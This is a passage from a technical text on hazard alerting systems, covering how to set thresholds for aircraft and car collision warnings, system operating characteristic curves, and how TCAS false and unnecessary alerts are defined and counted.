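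A missed crack in an aircraft wing can kill everyone on board, which favours a lenient threshold, but cracks are so rare that even a fairly strict threshold can ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents (electric currents induced in the metal). The technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from 0 to nearly 1. Differences in skill explained some of this spread, since the average area under the ROC curve ranged from about 0.95 at the best bases to 0.55 at the worst. But technicians at the same base had fairly similar accuracy, and the spread of false-alarm rates suggests that nobody was controlling their thresholds.

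Swets and colleagues found no sign that the inspection industry had responded by systematically using reasoned thresholds, but commercial weather forecasters had been using the cost formula since at least the mid-1970s. They had good records of how often each kind of weather occurred, whereas inspectors can find out for certain whether a metal specimen has a crack only by destroying it.

### An alert as one piece of the pilot's evidence

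The cost rule treats the alert as the final decision, but a pilot who hears one can check the instruments or look out of the window before acting. Curry and Neu (1984), in *A Model for the Effectiveness of Aircraft Alerting and Warning Systems*, worked out how this affects expected cost. They modelled the pilot as a signal detector who combines the alert with independent evidence, which they call cross-check information. They varied the strength of that evidence, the pilot's own threshold, the system's error rates and the pilot's past experience of the system's accuracy.

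They reported that, for rare events, expected cost rises greatly if the pilot ignores what the alert implies about the probability of a hazard. They also reported that expected cost in these cases is insensitive to false alerts (Type 1 errors) and is sensitive to missed hazards (Type 2 errors) only when the cross-check information is ambiguous.

The imaginary system, at its best threshold, shows why the first two results are plausible. Suppose the pilot sees something on the traffic display that is 30 times as probable under a hazard as in a harmless case, and that the pilot's errors are independent of the system's. The probability of a hazard after an alert is 4%, so the pilot should raise it to about 55%. A pilot who ignored the alert would start from 1 in 10,000 and reach only 0.3%. If the system gave twice as many false alerts, the first figure would drop to 38%, still far above the level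 at which a careful pilot would act. When the display shows nothing suspicious, the pilot can dismiss most false alerts before making an unneeded manoeuvre.

The result on false alerts depends heavily on the pilot having independent evidence, time to consult it and a sound idea of how often the system is right. A pilot in cloud with seconds to respond may have no useful cross-check. For that pilot, a false alert is more likely to lead to an unneeded manoeuvre, and a missed alert to an accident.

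Air traffic controllers depart from the simple model too. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (2008), an FAA paper, examines cases in which controllers acted independently of an alert or waited for more information before responding to one. It concludes that traditional signal detection theory does not fully explain such decisions. Waiting also has drawbacks, and designers of newer collision warnings calculate the consequences of a whole sequence of decisions instead of one.

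### Unknown costs, changing base rates and who pays

Swets and colleagues argue that any consistent threshold implies some ratio of costs, whether or not anyone states it. They are answering critics of the cost rule, who often say that nobody can put a number on a death. Their legal example of this difficulty is that no court has ever said how many harmless people a hospital should detain as dangerous to avoid releasing one who turns violent. If a designer states the ratio, critics can challenge it and help correct it, but nobody can argue with an appeal to intuition.

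The designer needs to know only roughly how many times worse a miss is than a false alert. If a miss in the imaginary system is really as bad as 1,000 false alerts, a designer who guesses 300 or 3,000 will choose a threshold that causes just under 20% more total harm than the best one. But a guess of 10 leads to more than three times the lowest possible harm.

Experts can disagree widely about how bad a miss is compared with a false alert. Swets and colleagues cite a survey of medical directors at AIDS counselling and testing centres, which asked how probable an infection must be before they would discuss reduced life expectancy with a patient. A quarter would do so at a probability above 15%, while half would wait for at least 95%. By the cost rule, a threshold of 15% means that failing to raise the subject with an infected patient is about six times as bad as raising it with an uninfected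 one. A threshold of 95% means that it is one nineteenth as bad. These ratios differ by a factor of about 100. No calculation can settle which is right, but this one shows that the two groups disagree about the relative harm of the two errors.

A changing base rate is easier to handle. Suppose that hazards become ten times rarer and the imaginary system keeps its threshold of 2.82. The cost per million encounters falls to about 2,700, but raising the threshold to 3.32 would reduce it to about 1,400. The system could avoid the extra cost by calculating the probability of a hazard from an up-to-date base rate and alerting when it reaches 1 in 1,001, as before, because the cutoff on probability depends only on costs.

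A change in the base rate is harder to notice when hazards are rare. If a fleet meets 100 hazards a year and the number doubles, the increase will be clear from its records within months, but if it meets one a year, a doubling could take a decade to confirm. For the rarest hazards, designers have to estimate the base rate from precursors, such as aircraft passing too close, and hope that the ratio of precursors to accidents stays steady.

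The rule gives no good answer when misses and false alerts harm different people, because it adds up the harms as if they all fell on one person. With cockpit warnings, passengers bear the harm from most misses, while crews, airlines and controllers bear the burden of false alerts. Swets and colleagues note that a single aircraft circling after a wind-shear alarm can strain controllers at a busy airport for several hours. In insurance examinations, a false positive can impose lifetime costs on the applicant, while the insurer benefits from the screening.

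Each party will therefore prefer a different threshold. A manufacturer that expects lawsuits over misses but none over false alerts might act as if one miss were as bad as 100,000 false alerts. If the true ratio for everyone together were 1,000, the manufacturer's threshold would make the imaginary system give 33,500 false alerts per million encounters instead of 2,400, and catch about three more hazards. Adding up everyone's losses openly would expose this imbalance, but deciding whose losses count, and how much, is a political or ethical choice. Capping false alerts per crew is one way to protect the people who have to deal with them, even if it increases total losses.

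### Testing whether a low false-alarm rate is real

Whichever rule sets the threshold, somebody has to check that the system achieves the promised F. Suppose a specification calls for an F below 0.00001, or one false alert in 100,000 harmless cases. If F were exactly 0.00001, the probability of seeing no alerts in n independent harmless cases would be (1 − 0.00001)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 300,000. Testers therefore need about 300,000 harmless cases without an alert to show with 95% confidence that F is below the limit. In general, the number of alert-free cases needed for that level of confidence is about 3 divided by the limit on F.

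At 1,000 encounters per pilot per year, 300 pilots would need a year to accumulate 300,000 cases. One false alert during the test raises the requirement to about 474,000 cases. A system that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true F is 0.000005, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 cases without a false alert. To have a 74% chance, its true F must be a tenth of the limit.

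The cost-minimizing threshold for the imaginary system is much easier to test than one that makes half the alerts true, because its F is 0.0024 rather than about 0.00008. Confirming the lower rate takes at least 37,000 harmless cases. Testers could rule out an F above 0.005 with about 600 harmless cases if none set off an alert, but at the expected rate one or two would, so they would need a somewhat larger sample.

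All these figures assume independent cases. If the same faulty transponder or awkward approach path accounts for many of the encounters, 300,000 of them may provide much less information than 300,000 independent ones would. Testers also need hazards to measure H. Showing with 95% confidence that H is at least 0.97 takes 99 hazards detected in a row, about as many as the imaginary system meets in a million encounters. Simulation can supply hazards much faster, provided that they are as hard to detect as real ones.

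## System operating characteristic curves

The calculations so far have counted every alert on a real hazard as a hit, however late it comes. If the imaginary system gave its 99 correct alerts two seconds before each collision, its H would still be 0.99, but the crews would have no time to turn or climb. An ROC curve doesn't show whether alerts come too late to help, or so early that most crews would have avoided the hazard without them.

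In their framework for runway safety systems, Parasuraman and colleagues ask designers to check detection with an ROC curve, and then to check the whole system, including the controllers, pilots and procedures, with a system operating characteristic (SOC) curve. If a design fails either check, the designers revise its alerting rules and start again.

### The two axes

James Kuchar developed the SOC approach at MIT in the 1990s. His doctoral thesis was *A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems* (1995), and a later paper, *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (1997), applied the method to cars. It compares two possible futures from the moment when the system might alert. On the nominal path, there is no alert and the operator carries on as before. On the avoidance path, the alert sounds and the operator responds. Let P_N be the probability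 of an accident on the nominal path and P_A the probability of one on the avoidance path. The curve plots

- on the horizontal axis, the probability of an unnecessary alert, P(UA) = 1 − P_N
- on the vertical axis, the probability of a successful alert, P(SA) = 1 − P_A.

An alert is unnecessary if there would have been no accident without it, and successful if there is no accident after it. The same alert can be both, so a high P(SA) alone does not show that the alert helped. The benefit is P(SA) − P(UA), which equals P_N − P_A, the amount by which the alert reduces the probability of an accident. On the graph, this is the height of a point above the diagonal. An alert on the diagonal does not change the probability of an accident, and one below it increases that probability. The ideal alert is in the upper left corner, where an accident is certain without it and impossible with it.

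P(UA) is the probability that an alert at this point would turn out to be unnecessary, so it is closer to 1 − PPV than to F and depends on how often operators get out of trouble unaided. Better training can therefore move an SOC curve even if the equipment stays the same, but it would not move an ROC curve.

### Building the curve

An analyst needs three models to draw the curve. The first gives the likely size of the sensor errors, the second predicts where each vehicle will go, and the third describes how long the operator takes to respond and what manoeuvre follows.

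The analyst then chooses a threshold, such as 300 feet from an obstacle, and starts a simulated encounter there. The computer draws a random sensor error, so the true position differs slightly from the measured one, and runs the encounter without an alert. It then runs the encounter again with an alert, drawing a response time from the third model. The computer repeats this process thousands of times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. The share of runs without an alert that end in an accident is an estimate of P_N, and the share of runs with an alert that do so is an estimate of P_A. Together they give one point on the curve, and the analyst moves the threshold and repeats the simulation to get the next.

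The second model is usually the hardest to get right. *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) describes three kinds. A single-path model extends the current motion and allows for error by enlarging the hazard, for example by treating any approach within a certain distance as a collision. A worst-case model uses a set of possible paths, and can show whether a collision is possible but not how probable it is. A probabilistic model also gives each path a probability, which the SOC curve requires.

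### A worked example: braking for a stopped car

*Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, an MIT master's thesis (Jones, 2007), considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 60 miles per hour, or 88 feet per second. If the car can brake at 0.8 g, or 25.8 feet per second squared, it needs 88²/(2 × 25.8), or about 150 feet, to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond travels another 132 feet first, so needs an alert about 280 feet from the stopped vehicle. Jones suggests that a distracted or sceptical driver might take 3 or even 6 seconds, which would require alerts at about 415 or 680 feet.

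Hansman's lecture defines the alert time as (r − d)/v, where r is the distance to the obstacle, d the braking distance and v the speed. This is the number of seconds the driver has before braking must begin. The lecture also gives a lognormal distribution for response times, with a long tail of slow responses, a most common value of 1.07 seconds and a dispersion of 0.49. If the dispersion is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time, half of drivers respond within 1.36 seconds, 78% within 2 seconds and 95% within 3 seconds.

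The example also needs an assumption about what drivers do without an alert. In this example, 1,600 cars are heading for stopped vehicles with four seconds left before they must brake. Each second, half of the drivers who have not yet braked notice the obstacle and brake. That leaves 800 cars still approaching with three seconds left, 400 with two, 200 with one and 100 with none, and those 100 crash. The example also assumes that the alert does not interfere with drivers who notice the obstacle unaided, that everyone brakes at 0.8 g and that the sensor is perfect.

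| Alert time (seconds) | Distance from obstacle (feet) | P(UA) | P(SA) | Unnecessary alerts | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 238 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 100 | 74 |
| 2 | 326 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 300 | 22 |
| 3 | 414 | 0.88 | 0.993 | 700 | 5 |
| 4 | 502 | 0.94 | 0.999 | 1,500 | 1 |

With an alert time of two seconds, 400 cars trigger the alert. Of these, 300 would have stopped anyway, so P(UA) is 300/400, or 0.75. Among the other 100, about 22 drivers respond too slowly and crash, so P(SA) is 1 − 22/400, or about 0.95. The benefit of the alert is the difference, about 0.2.

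The sensor makes no errors in this example, so its ROC curve for detecting stopped cars would be perfect in every row. The rows differ only because of how much time the drivers have and what they would have done without help.

### Where to put the threshold

Moving the alert time from one second to two adds 200 unnecessary alerts and prevents about 52 collisions, or roughly four unnecessary alerts for each collision prevented. Moving from two seconds to three adds about 25 for each collision prevented, and moving from three to four adds about 200. If a collision is as bad as 100 unnecessary alerts, three seconds is the best choice in the table. If it is as bad as 1,000, the alert should come at least four seconds ahead.

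Jones expresses the choice of threshold as a slope, as in ROC analysis. The slope of the SOC curve at the best threshold equals the cost of an unnecessary alert divided by the cost of a missed detection. Jones places the best threshold where the slope is 1, which is right only if the two costs are equal.

The slope can also mislead because P(UA) and P(SA) describe only the cars that reach the threshold, and fewer cars reach a late threshold than an early one. The slope between three and four seconds is about 0.09, which would imply that the earlier alert is worthwhile if a collision is at least as bad as 11 unnecessary alerts. The counts in the table give a figure of about 200 instead. The slope rule gives the right answer if the analyst first converts both axes to shares of the same 1,600 encounters.

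### Better sensors or faster responses

An SOC curve can also show which part of a system to improve. For rear-end collisions, Kuchar compared the benefits of more accurate sensors with those of faster responses and harder braking. Uncertainty in human response time had the greatest effect on performance, while the expected sensor errors made no significant difference.

The braking example shows why. With an alert time of two seconds, the expected number of collisions is 21.6. If the measured distance were wrong by 10 feet, too long half the time and too short the other half, the alert would come 0.11 seconds early or late, and the expected number would rise only to 21.8. If every driver responded half a second faster, the expected number would fall to about 11. If every driver took exactly 1.36 seconds, the median time, there would be no collisions, so they come entirely from the slow tail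 of the response-time distribution.

Kuchar's finding is about measurement accuracy, but a car's warning system can fail in other ways. Jones describes a car that points briefly at an object beside the road as it rounds a bend. A simple system would project the car's path in a straight line, predict a collision and alert, even if it measured the distance perfectly. To avoid this, the system needs information about where the driver intends to go.

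### When no threshold is good enough

Suppose a carmaker wants to prevent 90 of the 100 collisions with no more than 300 unnecessary alerts. Preventing 90 requires an alert time of about 2.55 seconds, which produces about 485 unnecessary alerts, so no threshold meets both requirements. If drivers responded 0.55 seconds faster, an alert time of two seconds would meet both requirements.

Jones tried to speed up drivers' responses by adding an early, unobtrusive alert before a car's urgent warning and a display showing where the hazard was. In a driving simulator, people with these additions avoided hazards more effectively than people who got only the urgent warning, and they tended to respond earlier and more consistently. Under Jones's assumptions, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond can still swerve around a stopped car from about 230 feet away, 50 feet closer than braking allows,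 but only if the next lane is clear.

Some alerts are useless at any threshold. If a warning distracts drivers during a difficult manoeuvre, its whole curve may lie below the diagonal, and the designer should leave it out. Jones also warns that frequent unnecessary alerts can lower a good curve towards the diagonal as drivers lose trust. If the four-second setting made every driver one second slower to respond, it would leave about five collisions, roughly the same as the three-second setting, which would produce fewer than half as many unnecessary alerts.

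### Alerting when escape becomes risky

In *A Probability-Based Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach*, Carpenter and Kuchar (1997) built an alerting system around one axis of the SOC curve. They considered two aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways, where one might blunder into the other's path. At the time, US rules for landings in cloud required the runways to be at least 4,300 feet apart for the two streams of aircraft to operate independently, or 3,400 feet at airports with a special radar system, the Precision Runway Monitor. With the monitor, a controller alerts the threatened crew by radio when the other aircraft enters a 2,000-foot-wide forbidden zone between the runways. In experiments with the most severe blunders, controllers took more than five seconds to respond over 20% of the time. Recordings of radio traffic suggested that controllers could usually transmit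 at once, but that the longest wait for a clear channel might be more than eight seconds. A cockpit warning would remove both delays.

Carpenter and Kuchar's system alerts when the probability of a collision during the escape manoeuvre reaches 0.001. This threshold fixes P(SA) at 0.999 on the SOC graph, whatever the resulting P(UA). The system can therefore delay an alert even when a collision is likely on the present course, as long as the crew can still escape safely later. Waiting gives the other pilot a chance to correct the error.

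They assumed that the threatened crew starts a climbing turn two seconds after the alert and that the other aircraft continues its present turn. They included random errors of about 35 feet in position, 2.5° in heading and 5° in bank angle, and counted any approach within 500 feet as a collision. They ran 10,000 simulations for each of many combinations of position, speed, heading and bank. When the true probability is 0.001, an estimate from 10,000 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0003. The cockpit computer could not run these simulations in flight, so they stored the results in tables, using a simplified shape for the alerting zone.

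They then tested the system in 42,822 simulated approaches, based on flights recorded in a simulator, with runways 1,700 to 3,400 feet apart.

| Outcome | Share of simulated approaches |
|---|---|
| No alert, and none needed | 93% |
| Alert that prevented a collision | 3.4% |
| Unnecessary alert | 3.3% |
| Collision caused by the escape manoeuvre | 0.028% |
| Collision after a late alert or no alert | 0 |

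The system caused 12 collisions in about 2,900 alerts, a rate of 0.0041, which is four times the design goal. The standard error is about 0.0012 even if the runs are independent, but the gap is probably too wide to be chance. All 12 collisions came from the two mildest blunders, a 5° bank and a 10° heading change. In three-quarters of them, the blundering aircraft had already crossed in front of or behind the threatened one, so the escape turn took the threatened aircraft towards it. Carpenter and Kuchar suggested suppressing alerts after such a crossing. They also suspected that they had oversimplified the alerting zone and assumed errors that were too small.

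More than 80% of the unnecessary alerts came when the aircraft would have passed within 1,000 feet of each other, and few pilots would complain about those. No unnecessary alerts occurred during normal approaches, even with runways 1,700 feet apart, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. About 6,600 runs used normal approaches by both aircraft, so by the rule for alert-free tests, they can show only that the rate is below about 0.00046. Carpenter and Kuchar cite an estimate of one blunder in 25 million parallel approaches, so a rate just below that limit would mean about 11,000 unnecessary alerts for each real blunder. The runs were also variations on a handful of recorded flights, so they provide less information than 6,600 separate approaches would.

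The first version of the system assumed that both aircraft were at the same altitude. If the blundering aircraft is higher, a climbing turn may be more dangerous than continuing the approach, which puts the alert below the diagonal. A system that evaluates only the escape path would then alert because escape had become dangerous. Adding an altitude check reduced unnecessary alerts by almost 40% and left the collision rate unchanged.

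### Three philosophies of alerting

Winder and Kuchar compare this system with two others for the same runways and find a different philosophy behind each.

The Precision Runway Monitor alerts when an aircraft departs from normal behaviour. This rule is reasonable when normal behaviour is well understood, and it requires little more than the aircraft's sideways position. But it ignores how dangerous the departure is. An aircraft far ahead of its neighbour triggers an alert when it enters the forbidden zone, even though it would have to slow down or turn sharply to cause a collision. An aircraft turning quickly towards its neighbour may need an alert before it enters the zone.

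A second system, Airborne Information for Lateral Spacing, developed by NASA and Rockwell-Collins, alerts when it predicts a specific hazard. It projects a range of possible paths for the blundering aircraft and alerts if any of them leads to a near collision within a set time. Requiring a plausible collision limits unnecessary alerts, so the design mainly addresses the horizontal axis of the SOC graph. Its weakness is that a collision may not look likely until escape has become difficult.

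Carpenter and Kuchar's system alerts when the options for escape are shrinking. It is designed to guarantee a minimum level of safety, which is plotted on the vertical axis, but it gives the designer less control over unnecessary alerts.

Winder and Kuchar argue that designers often start with one of these ideas and then add exceptions as problems appear, until the rules become needlessly complex. They recommend first listing all the performance goals, including the rates of accidents, false alarms and alerts that operators will think were wrong, and then choosing the simplest rules that meet them.

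### Limits of the curve

The accuracy of an SOC curve depends on the models used to compute it. Winder and Kuchar point out that a probabilistic model needs more evidence than a worst-case one. A worst-case model is adequate if the real path lies close to one of its paths, but a probabilistic model must also have accurate probabilities. A probability of 0.001 is hard to check for an event as rare as a blunder on a parallel approach. In the braking example, every value of P(UA) is determined by the assumption, not based on any data, that half the remaining drivers notice the obstacle each second.

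A fixed threshold also has a different SOC point in each situation. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 0.4 g, the braking distance doubles to 300 feet. An alert at 326 feet gives the driver two seconds to respond on a dry road but only 0.3 seconds on the wet one, and fewer than one driver in 1,000 would respond in time. Giving two seconds on the wet road would require an alert at about 476 feet. On a dry road, that alert would give 3.7 seconds and more than triple the unnecessary alerts. A system that can estimate the road's grip can vary its threshold, but the designer needs a curve for each condition.

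The curve also compares alerting now with never alerting, but a real system can wait a second and decide again. Winder and Kuchar account for these later decisions in *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*. Their approach is related to the dynamic programming used for the newest aircraft collision warnings.

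## What counts as a false alarm once people act on the warning

Suppose a collision warning tells a crew to climb, the crew climbs, and another aircraft passes safely underneath. The alert may have prevented a collision or interrupted a routine flight, and the record looks the same either way. The table of outcomes for the imaginary system separated 99 correct alerts from 9,999 false alarms, but an airline using the system would see 10,098 alerts and very few accidents.

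Winder and Kuchar define a false alarm in the same way as the SOC curve defines an unnecessary alert. The difficulty follows in four steps:

1. An alert is false if no accident would have followed without it.
2. The crew responds to the alert by manoeuvring.
3. The flight that would have happened without the alert therefore never takes place, and nobody can observe it.
4. Anyone who labels the alert has to rely on a model of what the aircraft would have done.

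Investigators can count misses directly, because without an alert the aircraft fly the path they would have flown anyway. They have to estimate hits, because pilots may change course after an alert. This makes the hit rate, H, uncertain as well as the PPV. Suppose an imaginary system misses one hazard. If a model's estimate is 99 hits, H is 99%, while estimates of 9 and 999 hits give 90% and 99.9%.

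Crews do not always manoeuvre as the second step assumes. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), which used radar recordings from core European airspace, found that pilots often do not fly resolution advisories correctly. When a crew ignores an advisory, the radar track is close to the path the aircraft would have taken without it. But crews probably ignore advisories mostly when they can see the other aircraft and judge it harmless, so a sample of ignored alerts would make the system look worse than it is.

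Even if we could observe the path an aircraft would have taken without the alert, whether the alert counted as false would depend partly on luck. If a situation has a 1 in 20 chance of ending in a collision, Winder and Kuchar's definition makes an alert there false 19 times out of 20. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) quotes a different definition from ICAO, under which an advisory is "unnecessary" if it follows the technical specifications although "there was not or would not have been a risk of collision". Under that definition, all 20 alerts would be necessary, because each situation carried a risk of collision. The definition sets no threshold below which a risk counts as none, and any two aircraft near each other have some risk of colliding.

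### Four kinds of alert under one name

People use "false alarm" for at least four kinds of alert, including some that are not false by any careful definition.

| Kind of alert | Example | Accident without the alert? | What would reduce such alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or data error | A garbled reply puts an aircraft where there is none | No | Better sensors or data |
| Situation in hand | An aircraft is climbing fast, but its crew is about to level off | No | Information about the crew's intentions |
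| Precaution | Another aircraft turns towards the threatened one, then turns back | No, but there could have been | A higher threshold, at the price of more misses |
| Avoidance | The crew climbs and escapes a collision | Yes | Fewer hazards |

Designers often use "false alert" only for alerts caused by sensor or data errors, and call an alert about a situation already under control a "nuisance alert". Hospitals have a similar category for alarms that are accurate but require no action.

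An alert can also cause the accident, as in 12 of Carpenter and Kuchar's simulated approaches. Winder and Kuchar point out that such an alert is both a false alarm and a hazard event. Someone who reads only the log would count it as correct because an accident followed. Winder and Kuchar also warn against defining the hazard too narrowly. A system designed only to prevent collisions between aircraft could send a crew into high ground, so the definition has to include terrain that an escaping aircraft might hit.

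The perceived incorrect alert is a separate category. It covers any alert, or absence of an alert, where the operator believes, at the time or later, that the system should have made a better decision with the information available. This can happen when a pilot thinks the risk was too small to justify the alert, finds the commanded manoeuvre unsafe, knows of an earlier alert that caused a hazard, or thinks the system should have alerted when it did not. The pilot may be mistaken. An alert that prevented a collision can seem pointless to a crew that never saw the other aircraft, and a crew may accept an unnecessary alert as reasonable.

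Winder and Kuchar assume in their design work that when operators lose confidence in a system they trusted at first, it is because alerts they perceived as incorrect have accumulated. They do not test this, but an experiment with drivers provides some evidence that the kind of alert matters.

### An experiment with false and unnecessary alerts

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, compared two collision warnings that were equally accurate in the usual sense, one prone to false alerts and the other to unnecessary ones. They assigned 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 to one of these warnings, an accurate warning or no warning, with 16 drivers in each group. All of them drove in a simulator, and half of each group also had to search for phrases on a touch screen while driving.

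Every driver met the same 17 events on a 27-minute drive at 35 miles per hour. Twelve were harmless, such as a vehicle that edged into the lane at an intersection and stopped. The other five, in which a vehicle pulled out or braked sharply, required the driver to act. All three warning systems alerted on those five. The accurate one gave no other alerts, while each of the flawed ones gave 12 more. The unnecessary alerts accompanied the harmless events, so drivers could see what had set them off. The false alerts came 100 metres before or after those events, about six seconds' drive away, and seemed random. Both flawed systems therefore had a PPV of 5/17, or 29%.

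| | Unnecessary alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 12 extra alerts at which drivers braked | 82% | 35% |
| Average reduction in speed (metres per second) | 3.35 | 0.23 |
| Trust in the system afterwards, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Drivers with the accurate system rated their trust at 3.3. Both they and drivers who got unnecessary alerts trusted their systems significantly more than drivers who got false alerts did. Even drivers with no warning braked at some harmless events, so some of the braking at unnecessary alerts was a response to the road, but drivers who got the alerts braked more often.

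The kind of alert also affected how drivers responded to real danger later. In the four dangerous events that developed gradually, drivers who had received unnecessary alerts braked more often than any other group. Drivers who had received false alerts slowed down less and swerved more, much like those with no warning. Lees and Lee concluded that designers should work harder to eliminate false alerts than unnecessary ones.

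The evidence for that advice is fairly thin. Collisions were rare and spread evenly across the groups, so the experiment does not show that unnecessary alerts prevent crashes. The fifth dangerous event, in which a parked car suddenly pulled out, produced no significant differences. Lees and Lee say their experiment could detect only large effects. The drivers got about one alert per mile, compared with one per 100 miles in a field test that Lees and Lee cite. Unnecessary alerts may also become annoying over months of driving. But the false alerts always came near a road event, so drivers may have learned something from them. In that case, the real contrast is larger than the measured one.

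### What TCAS advisories were about

Many collision alerts in US aviation occur in apparently safe situations. Olszta and Olson analysed 36,689 TCAS resolution advisories that FAA radars recorded around Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Dallas and Southern California in 2008 and 2009. In 66% of them, the aircraft passed about 500 feet apart vertically, and in another 7% about 1,000 feet apart. Both are normal separations. An airliner flying under instrument rules may legally pass 500 feet above or below a light aircraft flying under visual rules, and controllers keep two aircraft on instrument rules 1,000 feet apart.

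TCAS always issues an advisory when two level aircraft are 500 feet apart vertically and likely to pass close to each other horizontally, because its vertical threshold is at least 600 feet. When the vertical separation is 1,000 feet, the usual cause of an advisory is an aircraft climbing or descending towards its assigned altitude. TCAS has no data on the crew's intention to level off, so it projects the climb or descent past that altitude.

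Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, sorted advisories in US terminal areas by the operation in progress:

| Operation | Share of advisories |
|---|---|
| Visual separation of 500 feet | 51% |
| Airport traffic pattern | 15% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 12% |
| Controlled separation of 1,000 feet | 6% |
| Other | 16% |

So more than 80% came from normal operations. The share at 500 feet is lower than in the earlier analysis, probably because Olszta and Olson classified encounters by vertical distance, which would include some aircraft in traffic patterns or on parallel approaches.

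Few of these advisories resulted from sensor errors. The other aircraft was there, at roughly the altitude that TCAS measured, and the system followed its rules. The designers intended level aircraft 500 feet apart to get a "monitor vertical speed" advisory, which tells the crew not to change the aircraft's vertical path, because a sudden manoeuvre would leave little time to respond. An aircraft that began descending at 1,500 feet per minute would cover the 500 feet in 20 seconds.

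Because this advisory asks for no change, the crew flies on as it would have anyway. When the aircraft pass 500 feet apart, the radar has largely recorded what would have happened without the alert. By Winder and Kuchar's definition, nearly all of these advisories were false alarms, though the designers considered them precautions. Under ICAO's definition, whether they were false alarms depends on whether the chance of an unexpected climb or descent counts as a risk of collision.

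They also caused little disruption. Olszta and Olson found that about 80% of the advisories in the level and levelling-off encounters they classified required the crew only to hold or reduce its vertical speed, which a crew about to level off would do anyway. Climb and descend advisories, which generally require a vertical speed of at least 1,500 feet per minute, are more disruptive and also hide the path the aircraft would otherwise have taken. A designer who treats every unnecessary advisory as being as harmful as an unneeded climb would therefore exaggerate the harm from these alerts and set the threshold too high. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, gives far fewer advisories at 500 feet, so its designers did not think the precaution was worth keeping in most cases.

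The 80% figure does not imply a PPV of 20% for TCAS, because the "other" encounters were not necessarily dangerous and a few of the normal ones might have gone wrong without the advisory.

### Ways to label an alert

**Simulating the missing path.** An analyst can run the same encounter with and without the alert, as in the construction of an SOC curve. Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated a revision of TCAS on more than eight million simulated encounters derived from recorded US tracks, including some in which one pilot ignores the advisory. Paired runs can also identify alerts that cause harm. Holland and colleagues estimate that, for every 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would occur without TCAS, about 36 occur with it. The system fails to prevent about 20 of these and causes the other 16. (Their table gives 1.90% for the unresolved share, but the total of 3.60% and the stated improvement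 of 66% fit 1.98%.)

The accuracy of the labels "hit" and "false alarm" depends on the model of what crews would have done without the alert. Suppose an aircraft is 1,500 feet below another, climbing at 2,000 feet per minute, and cleared to level off 1,000 feet below it. A model that extends the climb in a straight line predicts that the aircraft will reach the other's altitude in 45 seconds, so every such alert counts as a hit. If the model instead assumes that crews level off correctly 999 times in 1,000, at most one such alert in 1,000 counts as a hit. An analyst who starts from recorded tracks must also remove the manoeuvres that crews made in response to real advisories, or the path "without the alert" will include the alert's effects.

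Parasuraman and colleagues recommend "shadow" operation, in which a new system runs on real traffic but nobody acts on its output. They note that for controller alerts this mainly tests for false alarms, because real incursions are so rare. Shadow operation comes closest to showing what would have happened without a warning. A shadow trial of the imaginary system over 100,000 encounters would produce about 1,010 alerts, about ten of them for real hazards, so it would measure the PPV as 1%, give or take 0.3 points. The people in those ten encounters would get no warning, which is acceptable only if they would have had none anyway. Once a system is in service, switching it off for a trial would be hard to justify.

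Fuzzy signal detection theory replaces the two states, hazard and no hazard, with a degree of hazard s between 0 and 1. The strength of the system's response, r, also runs from 0 to 1. Each case can then be divided among several outcomes, with shares that add up to 1. The smaller of s and r is its share as a hit, and the smaller of 1 − s and 1 − r is its share as a correct rejection. The gap between s and r counts as a miss if the hazard is greater and as a false alarm if the response is greater. In Parasuraman and colleagues' example, a hazard of 0.8 and a response of 0.9 make the case 0.8 of a hit, 0.1 of a false alarm and 0.1 of a correct rejection. This method removes the abrupt change at a legal limit. Controllers in en route airspace must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally, and a standard analysis treats 4.9 miles as a hazard and 5.1 miles as none. Parasuraman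 and colleagues report that a fuzzy analysis of URET, the controllers' conflict-prediction tool, picked out cases in which aircraft came within 5 miles although the tool had given only its weaker, yellow alert.

Fuzzy signal detection theory also suits graded warnings. If passing 500 feet apart has a hazard of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a full-strength instruction to climb counts as 0.7 of a false alarm, while a mild advisory with a strength of 0.3 contains no error. But analysts have to choose the function that turns distance into hazard, and if they use the distance that radar recorded, they still don't account for how close the aircraft would have come without the warning. Suppose an alert prompts a controller to turn an aircraft, which then passes 12 miles from the other one. The recorded hazard is close to zero, so the useful alert counts as almost entirely false.

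Ratings by pilots or controllers directly measure which alerts they considered incorrect, so they are the natural choice for studying trust. They are less reliable for judging safety, because a crew in cloud knows no better than the analyst whether the other aircraft would have levelled off.

Judging alerts by people's responses instead of their opinions creates other errors. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* describes controllers who acted independently of an alert. If a controller has already turned an aircraft away when the alert sounds, there is no response to count, so the alert would be classed as false even though the hazard was real. In the driving simulator, the same method would have classed most of the unnecessary alerts as true, because drivers braked at 82% of them.

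Collisions are too rare to count, so analysts instead count near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. This helps them find misses, because the data show when a near collision occurred without an alert. It doesn't help them identify hits, because an alert that prevents a near collision also prevents any record of one. Analysts also choose the distance limits, which affects how accurate TCAS appears. With a vertical limit of 100 feet, aircraft that pass 500 feet apart vertically count as harmless, but with a limit of 600 feet, every such pass would count as a hazard and TCAS would look almost perfect.

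### How the definition changes the PPV

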